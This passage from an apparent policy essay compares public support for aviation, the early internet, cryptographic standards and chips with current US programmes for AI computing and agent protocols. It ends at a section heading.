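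NACA also had reasons to welcome the publicity. President Hoover presented the trophy in 1930, but two years later he signed an order to abolish the agency. It survived only because Franklin Roosevelt won the election. NACA's executive secretary was also the treasurer of the association that awarded the trophy, and Hansen doesn't think that was a coincidence.

Some of the exaggeration has lasted. Mowery writes that the cowling cut an aircraft's drag by nearly 75%, but the flight tests suggest a much smaller figure. If engine power and propeller efficiency stay the same, an aircraft's drag coefficient (its drag after allowing for speed) changes with the inverse cube of its top speed. For the Hawk:

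(118 ÷ 137)³ ≈ 0.64

The Hawk's drag coefficient therefore fell by about 36%. The record-setting Lockheed went from 157 to 177 miles per hour, which implies a fall of about 30%. These are still very large reductions for a $25 piece of metal. The 75% figure may refer only to the drag that the engine caused.

A more serious criticism is that NACA missed the jet engine. Before the Second World War it was mainly a test centre and did little basic research, while laboratories in Germany and Britain did more. Mowery cites the historian Edward Constant, who called the United States a backwater in theoretical aerodynamics before 1940 and thought this was why its engineers failed to see what jets could do. Germany flew a jet aircraft in 1939, Britain in 1941 and the United States in 1942. The armed forces paid the whole cost of the first American jet engine.

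NACA's closeness to industry probably contributed to this failure as well as to its success. Manufacturers at a conference will mostly ask about the aircraft they already make. In 1926 their questions led to a better cover for piston engines, but such questions were unlikely to lead to a different kind of engine.

NACA also lost its lead in equipment. By the end of the war, aircraft makers had large test facilities of their own. In 1945 NACA still spent more on aircraft research than the industry did from its own funds, but by the mid-1950s NACA spent less than a fifth as much.

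The public tunnels were still useful because they saved companies from each building their own. A NASA advisory committee considered what would happen if the agency stopped its aeronautics research and companies replaced part of it, mostly working separately. It estimated that duplicated work would add nearly $1 billion in costs, in 1972 dollars, over the ten years from 1982. The advisers had some interest in a high figure, but their reasoning is sound.

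### Whether other industries can copy aviation

Mowery was cautious about treating aircraft research as a model for other industries. He thought that combining public research with support for adopting its results could work elsewhere, but aviation had advantages that few industries share, the most important being the military. The armed forces paid for about three-quarters of the nearly $104 billion (in 1972 dollars) that Americans spent on aircraft research between 1945 and 1982, while industry paid for only around 15%. Boeing also based its 707 airliner closely on a tanker it had developed for the Air Force.

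Aircraft makers also had unusual customers, because from 1938 to 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, kept airlines from competing on price. Airlines competed on service instead, so they bought new aircraft as soon as they could, and passengers paid for them through higher fares.

The return on aircraft research therefore depends heavily on which costs are included. Counting only the cost of civilian research, public and private, Mowery estimated a return of 11.5% a year if airlines benefited at once, and more than 24% if the benefits took seven years to arrive. Adding a quarter of military research to the costs reduced the first figure to under 2%. When he added the full cost of the airline rules, the return was negative whatever he assumed about the delay. He called these calculations illustrative, but they are a reason not to treat aviation as simple proof that public research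 is worth its cost.

Aircraft makers also had engineers who could use what NACA published, and competition for the airlines' orders gave them a reason to do so. Carmakers had engineers too, but government research on cleaner cars in the 1970s was less successful. Every carmaker had to meet the same emissions standards, so none gained by adopting a new technology before its rivals, and they all benefited from resisting together. The industry showed little enthusiasm for a joint research programme, and the Reagan administration ended it.

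Like the aircraft makers, AI companies have plenty of researchers who can use published results, and they adopt good ideas within months. If public test facilities fail in AI, the cause is more likely to be the facilities themselves than a lack of companies using the results.

### Public computers for AI

AI's closest equivalent to a wind tunnel is a large computer on which researchers can train models and test how they behave. Universities have little computing of their own. Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

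The main American response is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on government and university computers, along with donations from companies, but owns no single large machine. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors.

*The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's initial resources had the computing power of about 5,000 H100 chips. Most of these resources were not available all year, and many were already near capacity with other kinds of research. Some are also fairly old. Texas Tech University's slides *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) list an Indiana University system with 360 A100 chips, the generation before the H100.

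In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. Its tasks include training users and running a national website for access (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for proposals, the money cannot pay for research or new computers. The foundation told FedScoop that its normal funding, rather than a new budget, would cover the centre.

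The Genesis Mission, the programme for using AI in government-backed science, is far larger. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 federal agencies, including research awards, scientific data and research facilities as well as computing. In October 2025 the Energy Department, where the mission began, announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice, a computer with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

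The table compares these programmes with a British computer, the European Union's plans and one company's cluster (a large group of chips that work together). The chips differ in speed, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Facility | Size | Money |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, United States | about 5,000 H100s or the equivalent at the start, mostly part-time | $35 million over five years for operations, no hardware |
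| Genesis Mission, United States | no overall figure; Solstice is to have 100,000 chips | more than $5 billion from federal agencies, only partly for computing |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation | £225 million |
| AI gigafactories, European Union (planned) | about 100,000 chips each in the original plan | about €30 billion for seven |
| Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI | about 200,000 chips in 2025 | no official figure |

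Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in 2025, has roughly as much computing power as the whole American pilot had at the start. Colossus, which belongs to just one of several frontier AI companies, had about forty times as many chips as either.

Not all of the Genesis mission's money is new, so the headline figure needs some caution. Zhang (2025) reported that the Energy Department announced $320 million of AI projects for the mission in December 2025, largely at its own laboratories. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says the department "recolored" this money as Genesis funding. The package included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that began in 2001.

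The mission also uses AI mostly as a tool for research on other subjects. Its projects include searching NASA's archives for discoveries, finding treatments for childhood cancers and speeding up the design of weapons parts. These may be excellent uses of public money, but researchers learn little about how AI models work by using one to predict a new alloy's properties. NAIRR has a tiny fraction of the money but is closer to NACA's role, because its goals include making AI easier to interpret and more secure.

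Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that the government chose 278 projects for the Genesis Mission from more than 5,000 applications, or about one in eighteen. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, large teams had to include a private partner, and companies took part in more of the winning projects than universities or national laboratories did.

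### A tunnel cannot build an aircraft

In 1929, NACA had the best wind tunnels in the country on a budget of $836,700. It could do this partly because wind tunnels only test aircraft, so a manufacturer with twice as many would learn more but wouldn't have any more aircraft to sell.

Unlike a wind tunnel, a cluster of AI chips can test an idea, train the product and then run it for customers. Companies therefore buy chips by the hundred thousand, and a government that wants the best cluster has to compete with firms that expect to earn money from theirs. The time scientists spend on such a cluster could also be sold to commercial users.

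This makes public ownership more awkward as well as more expensive. Manufacturers still had to build the aircraft that NACA tested for them, whereas when a company trains a model on a public cluster, the government has paid for some of the equipment that makes the product. That may be reasonable industrial policy, and it is one purpose of the European gigafactories, but it differs from publishing measurements that everyone can use.

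Tunnels also last much longer than AI chips. Engineers used the 1931 tunnel until 2009, but a chip falls well behind the newest ones within a few years. A government that builds a leading cluster must be ready to keep paying for new chips.

The last difference is that AI researchers have less reliable rules for predicting large-scale results from small tests. Munk's pressurised tunnel worked because engineers knew what a small model had to have in common with a real aircraft, and could arrange it by compressing the air. AI researchers use scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's average error from the errors of smaller ones. But these are much less help in predicting what a larger model will be able to do. The value of a new method can also depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

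Public computing for AI therefore looks more like NACA in 1955 than in 1930, because companies already have the bigger machines. But the public wind tunnels of the 1950s were still worth having, and a public cluster much smaller than xAI's can do much that a university laboratory can't.

### What a smaller machine can do

Many experiments don't need frontier scale, as Barnett's list of pretraining improvements showed. Dividing the pilot's 5,000 chips equally among the roughly 900 research teams and educators it had served by September 2026 would give each between five and six, only slightly more than the four a typical academic already had.

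It is better for researchers to take turns with a shared cluster than to split it into equal shares, though. NACA let manufacturers take turns with a large wind tunnel instead of giving each a small one. Suppose an experiment needs 1,000 chips for a week, or 168,000 chip-hours. A researcher with four chips would need almost five years to do that much computing, and couldn't do it at all if the model were too large to fit on them. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* describes the company's donation of one million H100 hours. Spread evenly over a year, that is only about 114 chips, but it is also enough for five experiments of this size, with some time left over.

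A good use for such a machine would be to make a counterpart to the wing catalogue. A public laboratory could train a family of models that differ in one respect at a time, such as the data or the order of training, and publish all of them along with the measurements. Companies have little reason to do this for their competitors' benefit, and university researchers usually can't afford it.

A similar effort began in 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to build fully open models for science. "Fully open" means the institute publishes the training data and methods as well as the finished model.

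Outside researchers can study a company's newest private models only if the company gives them access, no matter how large a public computer they can use.

Shared machines also don't automatically help the people with the least computing. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities were about 71% of the users of the foundation's shared computers between 2014 and 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Those universities probably have more projects that need a large computer. They also have staff to help with applications, which matters when deadlines are short. In March 2026, the Genesis Mission gave applicants about six weeks before the first deadline for $293 million in funding.

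### When companies donate the computing

Private companies supply much of the new public computing in the United States. By July 2026, companies and other partners in the Genesis Mission had promised more than $800 million in computing, access to AI models, some direct funding and other support, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). In October the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and credits, which are vouchers for a company's computing services. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the chip maker AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. Six other partners pledged the remaining $400 million.

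Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* that credits do not guarantee computing capacity. The companies sell the same machine time to paying customers, and it was unclear how they would set any aside for scientists. The dollar figures also depend on the companies' own prices, so a $200 million pledge may cost the donor much less.

Credits might affect what scientists study as well as how much they can do. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited large AI models, and used language models to identify each paper's funding and how it used the AI models it cited. They were interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Closed models are available only through a company's service, so scientists can't inspect them, and can't repeat a study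 if the company withdraws the model it used.

Papers that acknowledged company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to work mainly with an open-weight model, after adjusting for field, year and type of funder. About 82% of papers with no identified funding worked mainly with open-weight models. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to work mainly with an open-weight model. They were also 1.1 points more likely to modify or build on a model instead of just using it, while papers with company credits showed no detectable difference on this measure.

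One possible explanation is that researchers can run any model they like on a donated chip, while an OpenAI credit buys only OpenAI's services. Another is that the choice of model comes first, and scientists who already want to study GPT-4 apply for OpenAI credits. The result is also fragile, because it rests on only 940 papers with credits. About half of the difference disappears after accounting for the size of the models, and the difference shrinks to a statistically insignificant 1.1 points among papers whose authors' countries are known. The result is a reason to keep watching the effect of credits, but it isn't strong evidence that they distort science.

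Self-censorship is harder to measure than model choice. A team that uses OpenAI's credits to look for flaws in OpenAI's models could lose its access if the company declined to renew them, so a cautious team leader might choose a less sensitive topic. Nothing in the October pledges suggests that a company intends this, but the risk comes with depending on the organisation you study.

Manufacturers and the armed forces also had some influence over NACA, since they approved its cowling plan in advance. But Congress paid for the wind tunnel, so no manufacturer could shut it down. NACA was more vulnerable when it relied on loans, as scientists who rely on computing credits are today. In 1926 the Navy lent NACA an aircraft for flight tests of cowlings but soon asked for it back, and that part of the work stopped.

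Nvidia and AMD account for $1.5 billion of the $2.4 billion. They mainly sell chips, so they have less at stake in which company's model a scientist criticises than a donor that develops models. Researchers would have better protection with government-owned machines or money they could spend with any supplier. A reasonable compromise would be a contract that reserves a fixed number of chips for several years and gives the donor no say over their use. NAIRR's operations centre will have to coordinate public machines and company donations, and it has no money to buy its own computers if a donor leaves.

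## Open standards and the early internet

An aircraft maker could use NACA's wing measurements whatever its rivals did with them. Computer makers have to coordinate, because a network is only useful if the machines on it can exchange messages. The internet is the best-known case of a government helping to settle how machines would do this.

An interoperability standard is an agreed rule that lets products from different makers work together, such as the shape of an electrical plug. It differs from a measurement standard, such as the definition of the volt, and from a safety rule, such as a requirement that plugs must not catch fire. A plug that fits every socket can still be dangerous. The interoperability standards for computer networks are called protocols. A protocol sets the format of messages and what each machine should do when it receives one.

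### From telephone circuits to packets

A telephone call in the 1960s held a line open until someone hung up. This suited conversation, but computers send data in short bursts and would have left the line idle most of the time. Packet switching cuts a message into small pieces, each carrying the address of its destination. Machines at the junctions send each piece on separately and can steer it around a busy or broken line. Paul Baran developed the idea at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, and Donald Davies developed it independently at Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

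The Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA and now DARPA, wanted a network that would let its contractors share their expensive computers. IBM chose not to bid to build it, according to the National Research Council. Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, recalled Bell Laboratories engineers telling him in 1967 that packet switching wouldn't work. A much smaller company, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, won the contract and installed the first piece of the network, the ARPANET, in Los Angeles in September 1969. By 1975 the ARPANET had nearly 100 nodes.

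ARPA was also paying for radio and satellite networks, but the ARPANET's first protocol, NCP, worked only inside a single network. In 1973 Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf began to design a replacement, TCP/IP, that could connect different networks.

The IP part gives every machine a 32-bit address, enough for about 4.3 billion machines, and puts the destination's address on each packet. A gateway between two networks only has to read the address and pass the packet on. The TCP part runs on the computers at either end. The sender numbers the data, the receiver acknowledges what arrives, and the sender resends anything that goes missing. Because the computers at the ends correct the errors, the networks in between can be slow, unreliable and built by anyone.

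ARPA paid teams at Stanford, University College London and Bolt, Beranek and Newman to turn the design into working software. It then paid the University of California at Berkeley to build TCP/IP into its version of Unix, an operating system from Bell Laboratories. Universities could read and change the source code, and they quickly adopted Berkeley's version.

The ARPANET's managers set 1 January 1983 as the date for abandoning NCP, the network's old protocol. During 1982 they switched it off for a day, and later for two days, to warn sites that hadn't yet converted. They could do this because the Defense Department owned the network, and a site that didn't convert would lose its connection.

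### A public network with restrictions

Only ARPA's contractors could use the ARPANET, and other federal agencies had built their own networks. By 1986 those networks used a variety of protocols, including some from IBM and its competitor DEC, according to Living Internet's *Merit's History*. When the National Science Foundation (NSF) planned NSFNET, a network for all of American science, it hired Dennis Jennings, who had run the Irish universities' network. One of his first decisions was to use TCP/IP.

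NSFNET had three layers. A university connected to a regional network, which connected to a national backbone. NSF paid for the backbone and gave the regional networks money to get started, expecting them to find other income later. *UM Does Big Things*, a history of the University of Michigan's part in the project, notes that the regional networks paid nothing to use the backbone.

The first backbone was overloaded by 1987, so NSF chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster one with IBM and the telephone company MCI. IBM was already selling a rival type of network, but most campus networks ran TCP/IP by 1986, and IBM couldn't connect its large computers to them with adequate performance. Al Weis of IBM recalled in the project's final report, *NSFNET*, that the company learned a lot about TCP/IP from the work.

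NSF allowed traffic on the backbone only if it supported research and education, so companies needed another route for most business use. In 1991 ANS, a non-profit company formed by Merit, IBM and MCI, opened a private backbone for commercial traffic. Three other network companies set up an exchange to pass traffic to each other without using NSFNET. Competitors complained that ANS had an unfair advantage because it also ran the public backbone.

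The restriction left private carriers a market without competition from a free public service. When NSF closed its backbone in April 1995, commercial carriers were ready to take over. The backbone had grown from 217 connected networks in July 1988 to more than 50,000 by the time it closed.

### What it cost

*Amount of funding from ARPA?* (Press, 2009) lists the costs of the main networks, using figures Press had collected for an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine.

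| Network | US government spending, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| ARPANET | 25.0 |
| CSNET, for computer science departments | 5.0 |
| NSFNET backbone | 57.9 |
| NSF connections for universities | 30.0 |
| NSF international connections | 6.6 |
| Total | 124.5 |

The ARPANET figure is probably too low. Cerf (2009), in *Amount of funding from ARPA?*, guessed $50–70 million, which would raise the total to $150–170 million. It is unclear whether his guess covers ARPA's radio, satellite and internet programmes, because he first suggested they might be extra but wrote a day later that he had included them. Press, whose own figure came from a 1990 history of DARPA, accepted that it must rest on a narrow definition.

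The NSFNET figures also leave out what others contributed. Michigan's state government gave $5 million, and IBM and MCI provided more staff time and equipment than they had promised. Villamizar (1996), an engineer at ANS, believed that AT&T had bid $22 million a year for the 1987 contract, though he had no document to prove it. If he was right, three years at AT&T's price would have cost more than NSF's total spending on the backbone.

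Even twice the total would have been small for the companies involved. IBM spent roughly $5 billion a year on research and development at the end of the 1980s, so $124.5 million would have covered about nine days of that spending. IBM's competing network business alone had sales of several billion dollars a year.

But the networks also relied on earlier public spending that the table leaves out. Press put the cost of SAGE, a 1950s air-defence computer system, at $8 billion, 64 times as much as all the networks combined. He believed SAGE had trained most of the country's programmers at the time.

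### How a small payer could set the standard

A network becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Suppose a university gains $100 a year from every other site it can reach. A network with 100 other sites is worth $10,000 a year to it and one with 60 is worth $6,000, so the smaller network has to be $4,000 a year cheaper to compete. Otherwise, the next university joins the larger network and the gap widens. A modest sum spent on the first users can therefore decide which network wins, while the same sum might achieve nothing ten years later.

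The National Research Council similarly concluded that ARPANET and NSFNET gave the internet enough users to make it more attractive than the networks companies were selling.

IBM also had a head start, so that can't be the whole explanation. In the mid-1980s hundreds of thousands of its employees already used the company's internal network. But universities owned computers from many makers, and TCP/IP ran on most of them. It was also hard for any manufacturer's protocol to become the common one, because other manufacturers would have helped a competitor by adopting it. They could adopt TCP/IP without this problem because ARPA and NSF sold no computers.

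Companies had little reason to solve this problem themselves. In *Funding the future*, Klee Dienes, founder of a defence software company, tells Haddad that investors ask every startup about its "moat", meaning whatever stops other firms from using its work. The open internet overtook America Online and CompuServe even though they had moats and millions of paying subscribers.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

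Companies deserve some of the credit. Xerox developed Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers within a building, without direct government funding, although Ethernet built on an ARPA-funded radio network in Hawaii. By 1980, packet networks using X.25, a standard that telephone companies favoured, linked banks and research laboratories, according to *Networks and the Social Imagination*. So large computer networks would almost certainly have existed without ARPA.

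Europeans also contributed a great deal. Cyclades, a French research network, influenced the design of TCP/IP, especially the idea of leaving error correction to the computers at each end of a connection. Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau created the World Wide Web at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva funded by European governments. Without the web, most people might never have had much use for the internet. These contributions weaken the claim that American agencies created the internet, but most of their funding was also public.

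Minitel is a harder case for anyone who credits government with the internet's success. It was an online service that France's state telephone company opened to the public in the early 1980s, and many homes got the terminal for nothing. By 1990 millions of French people were banking, shopping and booking trains on it. Minitel had public money, a single standard and many early users, but it still lost to the internet, probably in part because the telephone service controlled the network and took a share of what services on it earned.

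OSI, a set of protocols that the International Organization for Standardization began developing in the late 1970s, is the most awkward case. It had the same purpose as TCP/IP and far more official support, including from European governments and the US government. From August 1990, US federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought network equipment, and the Defense Department itself planned to move to it eventually. Many agencies bought TCP/IP products anyway because those already worked, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

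OSI's committees had to satisfy manufacturers, telephone companies and governments whose interests conflicted, and they often agreed on the text of a standard before anyone had a working product. The group that maintained the internet's protocols, now called the Internet Engineering Task Force, was open to anyone who asked to join its mailing list. It distributed its specifications for free and expected people to try ideas out before standardizing them.

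The US government had therefore backed both sets of protocols. It supported TCP/IP with working software and connected users, and OSI mainly with a purchasing rule. TCP/IP became the standard. It also had several years' head start, so the difference in support may not fully explain the outcome. But OSI's failure makes it hard to argue that a government can establish a standard just by endorsing it.

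A commentary on the website CircleID argues that free connections were decisive in TCP/IP's success, which fits the rest of the evidence. It also claims that TCP/IP would have died if Senator Al Gore and his staff had not secured $5 billion for it from 1986. That figure is forty times Press's total and is hard to believe for networks alone, since the National Research Council puts federal funding for all computer science research at just under $1 billion in 1995.

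Public money probably deserves less credit for the existence of a worldwide computer network than for the fact that no company owns it.

### Protocols for AI agents

AI has a similar problem. An AI agent, a model that can act by itself, has to communicate with other software to do things like search a database or send an email. If each of *m* AI applications needs a separate connection to each of *t* tools, developers have to build *m* × *t* connections. With a shared protocol, they have to write only *m* + *t* pieces of software, one for each application and one for each tool. For 10 applications and 200 tools, that is 210 instead of 2,000.

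Anthropic published the most widely used protocol of this kind, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. The owner of a tool runs a small program that lists, in a fixed format, what the tool can do and what information it needs. The AI application shows this list to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the application sends a request in the same format and gets the result back. In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets one agent find out what another can do and give it a task.

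No government had to pay for the first users of these protocols. OpenAI adopted MCP, which its competitor Anthropic had developed, within about four months of its release. In June 2025, Google gave its own protocol, Agent2Agent, to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit funded largely by companies. Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund within the same foundation that December. Company engineers still do most of the work on both protocols, but Google and Anthropic no longer own them.

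The difference from the 1980s probably comes from what the companies sell. IBM earned billions from networks, so an open network threatened its business. Anthropic and Google sell access to models, which are worth more to customers if they can use more tools, so giving away the connection standard helps sell the models. Companies can still make it hard for customers to leave, for instance by storing an assistant's memory of a customer in a format that no other assistant can read. A public body could usefully press for a common format, because the company that holds the data has little reason to offer one.

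Safety is the other gap. A protocol that delivers instructions reliably will also deliver malicious ones, such as a command hidden in a web page that an agent reads. Some of the harm would fall on people who never chose to use the agent, so companies have too little reason to prevent it.

This is closer to what the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, already does. In 2025 NIST began adapting its general computer security controls to AI, covering problems such as model tampering and data of uncertain origin. In February 2026 it started an initiative on AI agents that leaves industry to write most of the protocols and supports research on security and on how an agent proves its identity. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have concentrated on management. Their main AI standard, from 2023, describes how an organisation should oversee its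 AI systems and contains no format for messages between agents.

After OSI, there is a good case for leaving the protocols to the people who use them. A government could still copy NSFNET by requiring open protocols in the AI services it buys or provides to scientists, such as those in the Genesis Mission. The effect would be smaller than in the 1980s, when public programmes supplied many of the internet's first users, because AI companies already have many users of their own.

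### The numbers nobody explained

Public encryption standards need upkeep even after everyone has adopted them. They let two computers understand each other, but they are also supposed to prevent anyone else from reading the messages, and NIST has to maintain confidence in that secrecy for decades.

In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Each of the main curves has an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, calculated with remainders after division by a large prime number. The designers produced *b* by putting a "seed" through a hash function, a calculation that nobody can reverse to find the input. This should have stopped anyone from choosing a convenient *b*, but a designer who knew of a secret weakness could have tried different seeds until one produced a weak curve.

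The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). People had some reason for suspicion. Cook points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) that the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

In October 2026 a team at Anthropic used its model Claude to find the origin of the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. The NSA had generated them with an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by rewriting the procedure himself. The seed for P-256, one of the best-known curves, was the 1,842nd that the generator produced after starting at 01:52:34 Greenwich time on 16 August 1997.

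The discovery leaves little room for the NSA to have cheated. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and Valsorda generously allowed the NSA to pick any of the first 16 usable curves after each start. That gives about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. The method critics had proposed for planting a weak curve needed about 2⁷⁰, roughly a trillion times as many. The generator also produced valid seeds that the NSA never published, about as many as it did publish, and nobody knows why.

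Most specialists had already trusted the curves, but Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in sound systems. He now recommends the NIST curves over their main competitor. A few lines in the original standard explaining how to repeat the procedure would have settled the matter in 2000.

### Checking a standard after adoption

A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, so governments want everyone to replace it. NIST chose the replacements more openly than the seeds had been chosen, letting anyone attack the candidates before it published the standards. It began the public selection process in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

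That process continues for further standards, and it is working. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that a Claude model had broken two test keys for HAWK, a candidate signature system, in a few hours on one server. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes a separate attack on HAWK by another team using an OpenAI model. No deployed system was at risk, because HAWK had not become a standard.

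On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results relevant to two of the finished standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To save time and space, the standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic's attack exploits that structure, but it requires a quantum computer that nobody has yet built.

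The attack matters because the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than exponentially as the lattice gets larger. Suppose two attacks both need 2⁶⁴ steps on a lattice of size 256. If the number of steps in the first grows exponentially with the size, doubling the size to 512 raises it to 2¹²⁸. If the second needs *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps, where *n* is the size, the same doubling raises the number only to 2⁸¹. Anthropic's attack is of the second kind, so larger lattices add much less protection than cryptographers had thought.

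However, the attack is far too slow to be practical at the sizes in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. Cryptographers generally regard 2¹²⁸ as out of reach. The stronger versions also use more lattice components of size 256 rather than larger ones, so the new formula doesn't apply to them directly. But the group expects the attack to improve soon.

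NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It also urged organisations to switch to them faster, and called for its own and other cryptographers' projections to be re-evaluated because AI has become so good at this kind of analysis. Switching quickly still makes sense because a quantum computer far smaller than the new attack requires would break the older systems.

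CIRG wants NIST to give priority to standards based on mathematics other than lattices, even if they are less efficient. One of the three standards from 2024 already provides signatures without lattices. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reports that the alternative for agreeing on secret keys is unfinished. Companies have little reason to develop a slower system that customers will want only if the main one fails. If the main one does fail, everyone will need the alternative at once, so a public body should expect to pay for this work.

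An executive order in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). NIST also tests whether products implement its encryption standards correctly, and one of its officials told CyberScoop that the queue of products waiting for testing would be in much better shape if the agency had not recently lost staff.

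## Joint research and early purchases in the chip industry

Governments can also help an industry by buying its products before other customers will, or by sharing the cost of research that rival companies do together. The American chip industry is the usual example of both. The two happened about 25 years apart and dealt with different problems, though people often conflate them. The government was an early buyer in the early 1960s, when chips were promising but too expensive for most customers. It shared the cost of joint research in the 1980s, when chip makers had plenty of customers but were losing them to Japanese competitors.

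### The first customers for integrated circuits

A transistor is a small electrical switch. In the 1950s workers had to solder each one to the other parts of a circuit by hand, and the equipment could fail at any joint. An integrated circuit, the kind of chip now in every computer, has its transistors and their connections on a single piece of material, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and the next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild found a practical way to make them in quantity.

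Private companies were sceptical at first. IBM, the largest private customer of every major chip maker, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers, according to Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988), a history of the government's role in the industry. But in 1962 NASA announced that the guidance computer for its Apollo missions to the Moon would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Weight and reliability mattered far more than price in a spacecraft or a missile.

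The Apollo computer project needed 200,000 circuits from Fairchild, according to the Computer History Museum. Texas Instruments won a contract to develop 13 circuits for Minuteman, which the museum calls the industry's first major custom design programme. The table combines Slomovic's sales figures with average prices from economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry.

| Year | Total sales, in millions | Government purchases, in millions | Government share | Average price |
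|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 | $4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 | $15 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 | $35 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 | $57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 | $78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 | $98 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 | $115 | 37% | $2.33 |

Government purchases rose every year and totaled $402 million. The government's share fell because private sales grew from nothing to $197 million a year.

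The average prices are rough. According to EEJournal, the Apollo engineers could buy a mass-produced Fairchild circuit for $29.10 in 1962, while Texas Instruments was charging $1,000 for hand-built ones. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) put the average for 1963 nearer $20 and projected that it would fall to $1 by 1970.

### How orders bring prices down

A chip factory makes many circuits at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, then tests them and throws away those that don't work. Suppose a wafer costs $100 to process and holds 100 circuits. Each working circuit costs $20 if five of them work, and $2 if 50 do. Engineers learn what spoils circuits mainly by making a lot of them.

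Economists describe this with a learning curve:

*c*(*n*) = *c*₁ × *n*⁻ᵇ

Here *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *n* is the number made so far, and *b* measures how quickly the cost per unit falls as output grows. Mowery (2011) reports in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* that the cost of early semiconductor devices fell by 20–30% each time total output doubled. That corresponds to a *b* between 0.32 and 0.51.

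The prices in the table fit this pattern. Dividing each year's sales by the average price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Cumulative output rose from 80,000 to about 244 million over that period, which is between 11 and 12 doublings. The price fell from $50 to $2.33, or about 23% per doubling. This is only a rough check, because prices can fall faster or slower than costs and the circuits were changing.

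While a circuit still costs $50 to make, a manufacturer can't sell it for $3 without losing money, so someone has to pay for the early, expensive circuits. A chip maker can do this alone by selling at a loss, as Fairchild did with some circuits in 1964. But its engineers may take what they have learned to a competitor, so the company pays for all of the learning and keeps only part of the benefit. Production experience therefore has the same spillover problem as research.

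The military deliberately spread the knowledge further by requiring a "second source" for each circuit, another American company that could make an identical one if the first supplier failed. Mowery explains that companies had to share their designs and a good deal of their manufacturing knowledge to meet this requirement.

The American armed forces were also willing to buy from companies that had rarely or never supplied them, while European defence ministries mostly stayed with established suppliers. In 1959 new firms received 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of the industry's sales.

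### Better at buying than at inventing

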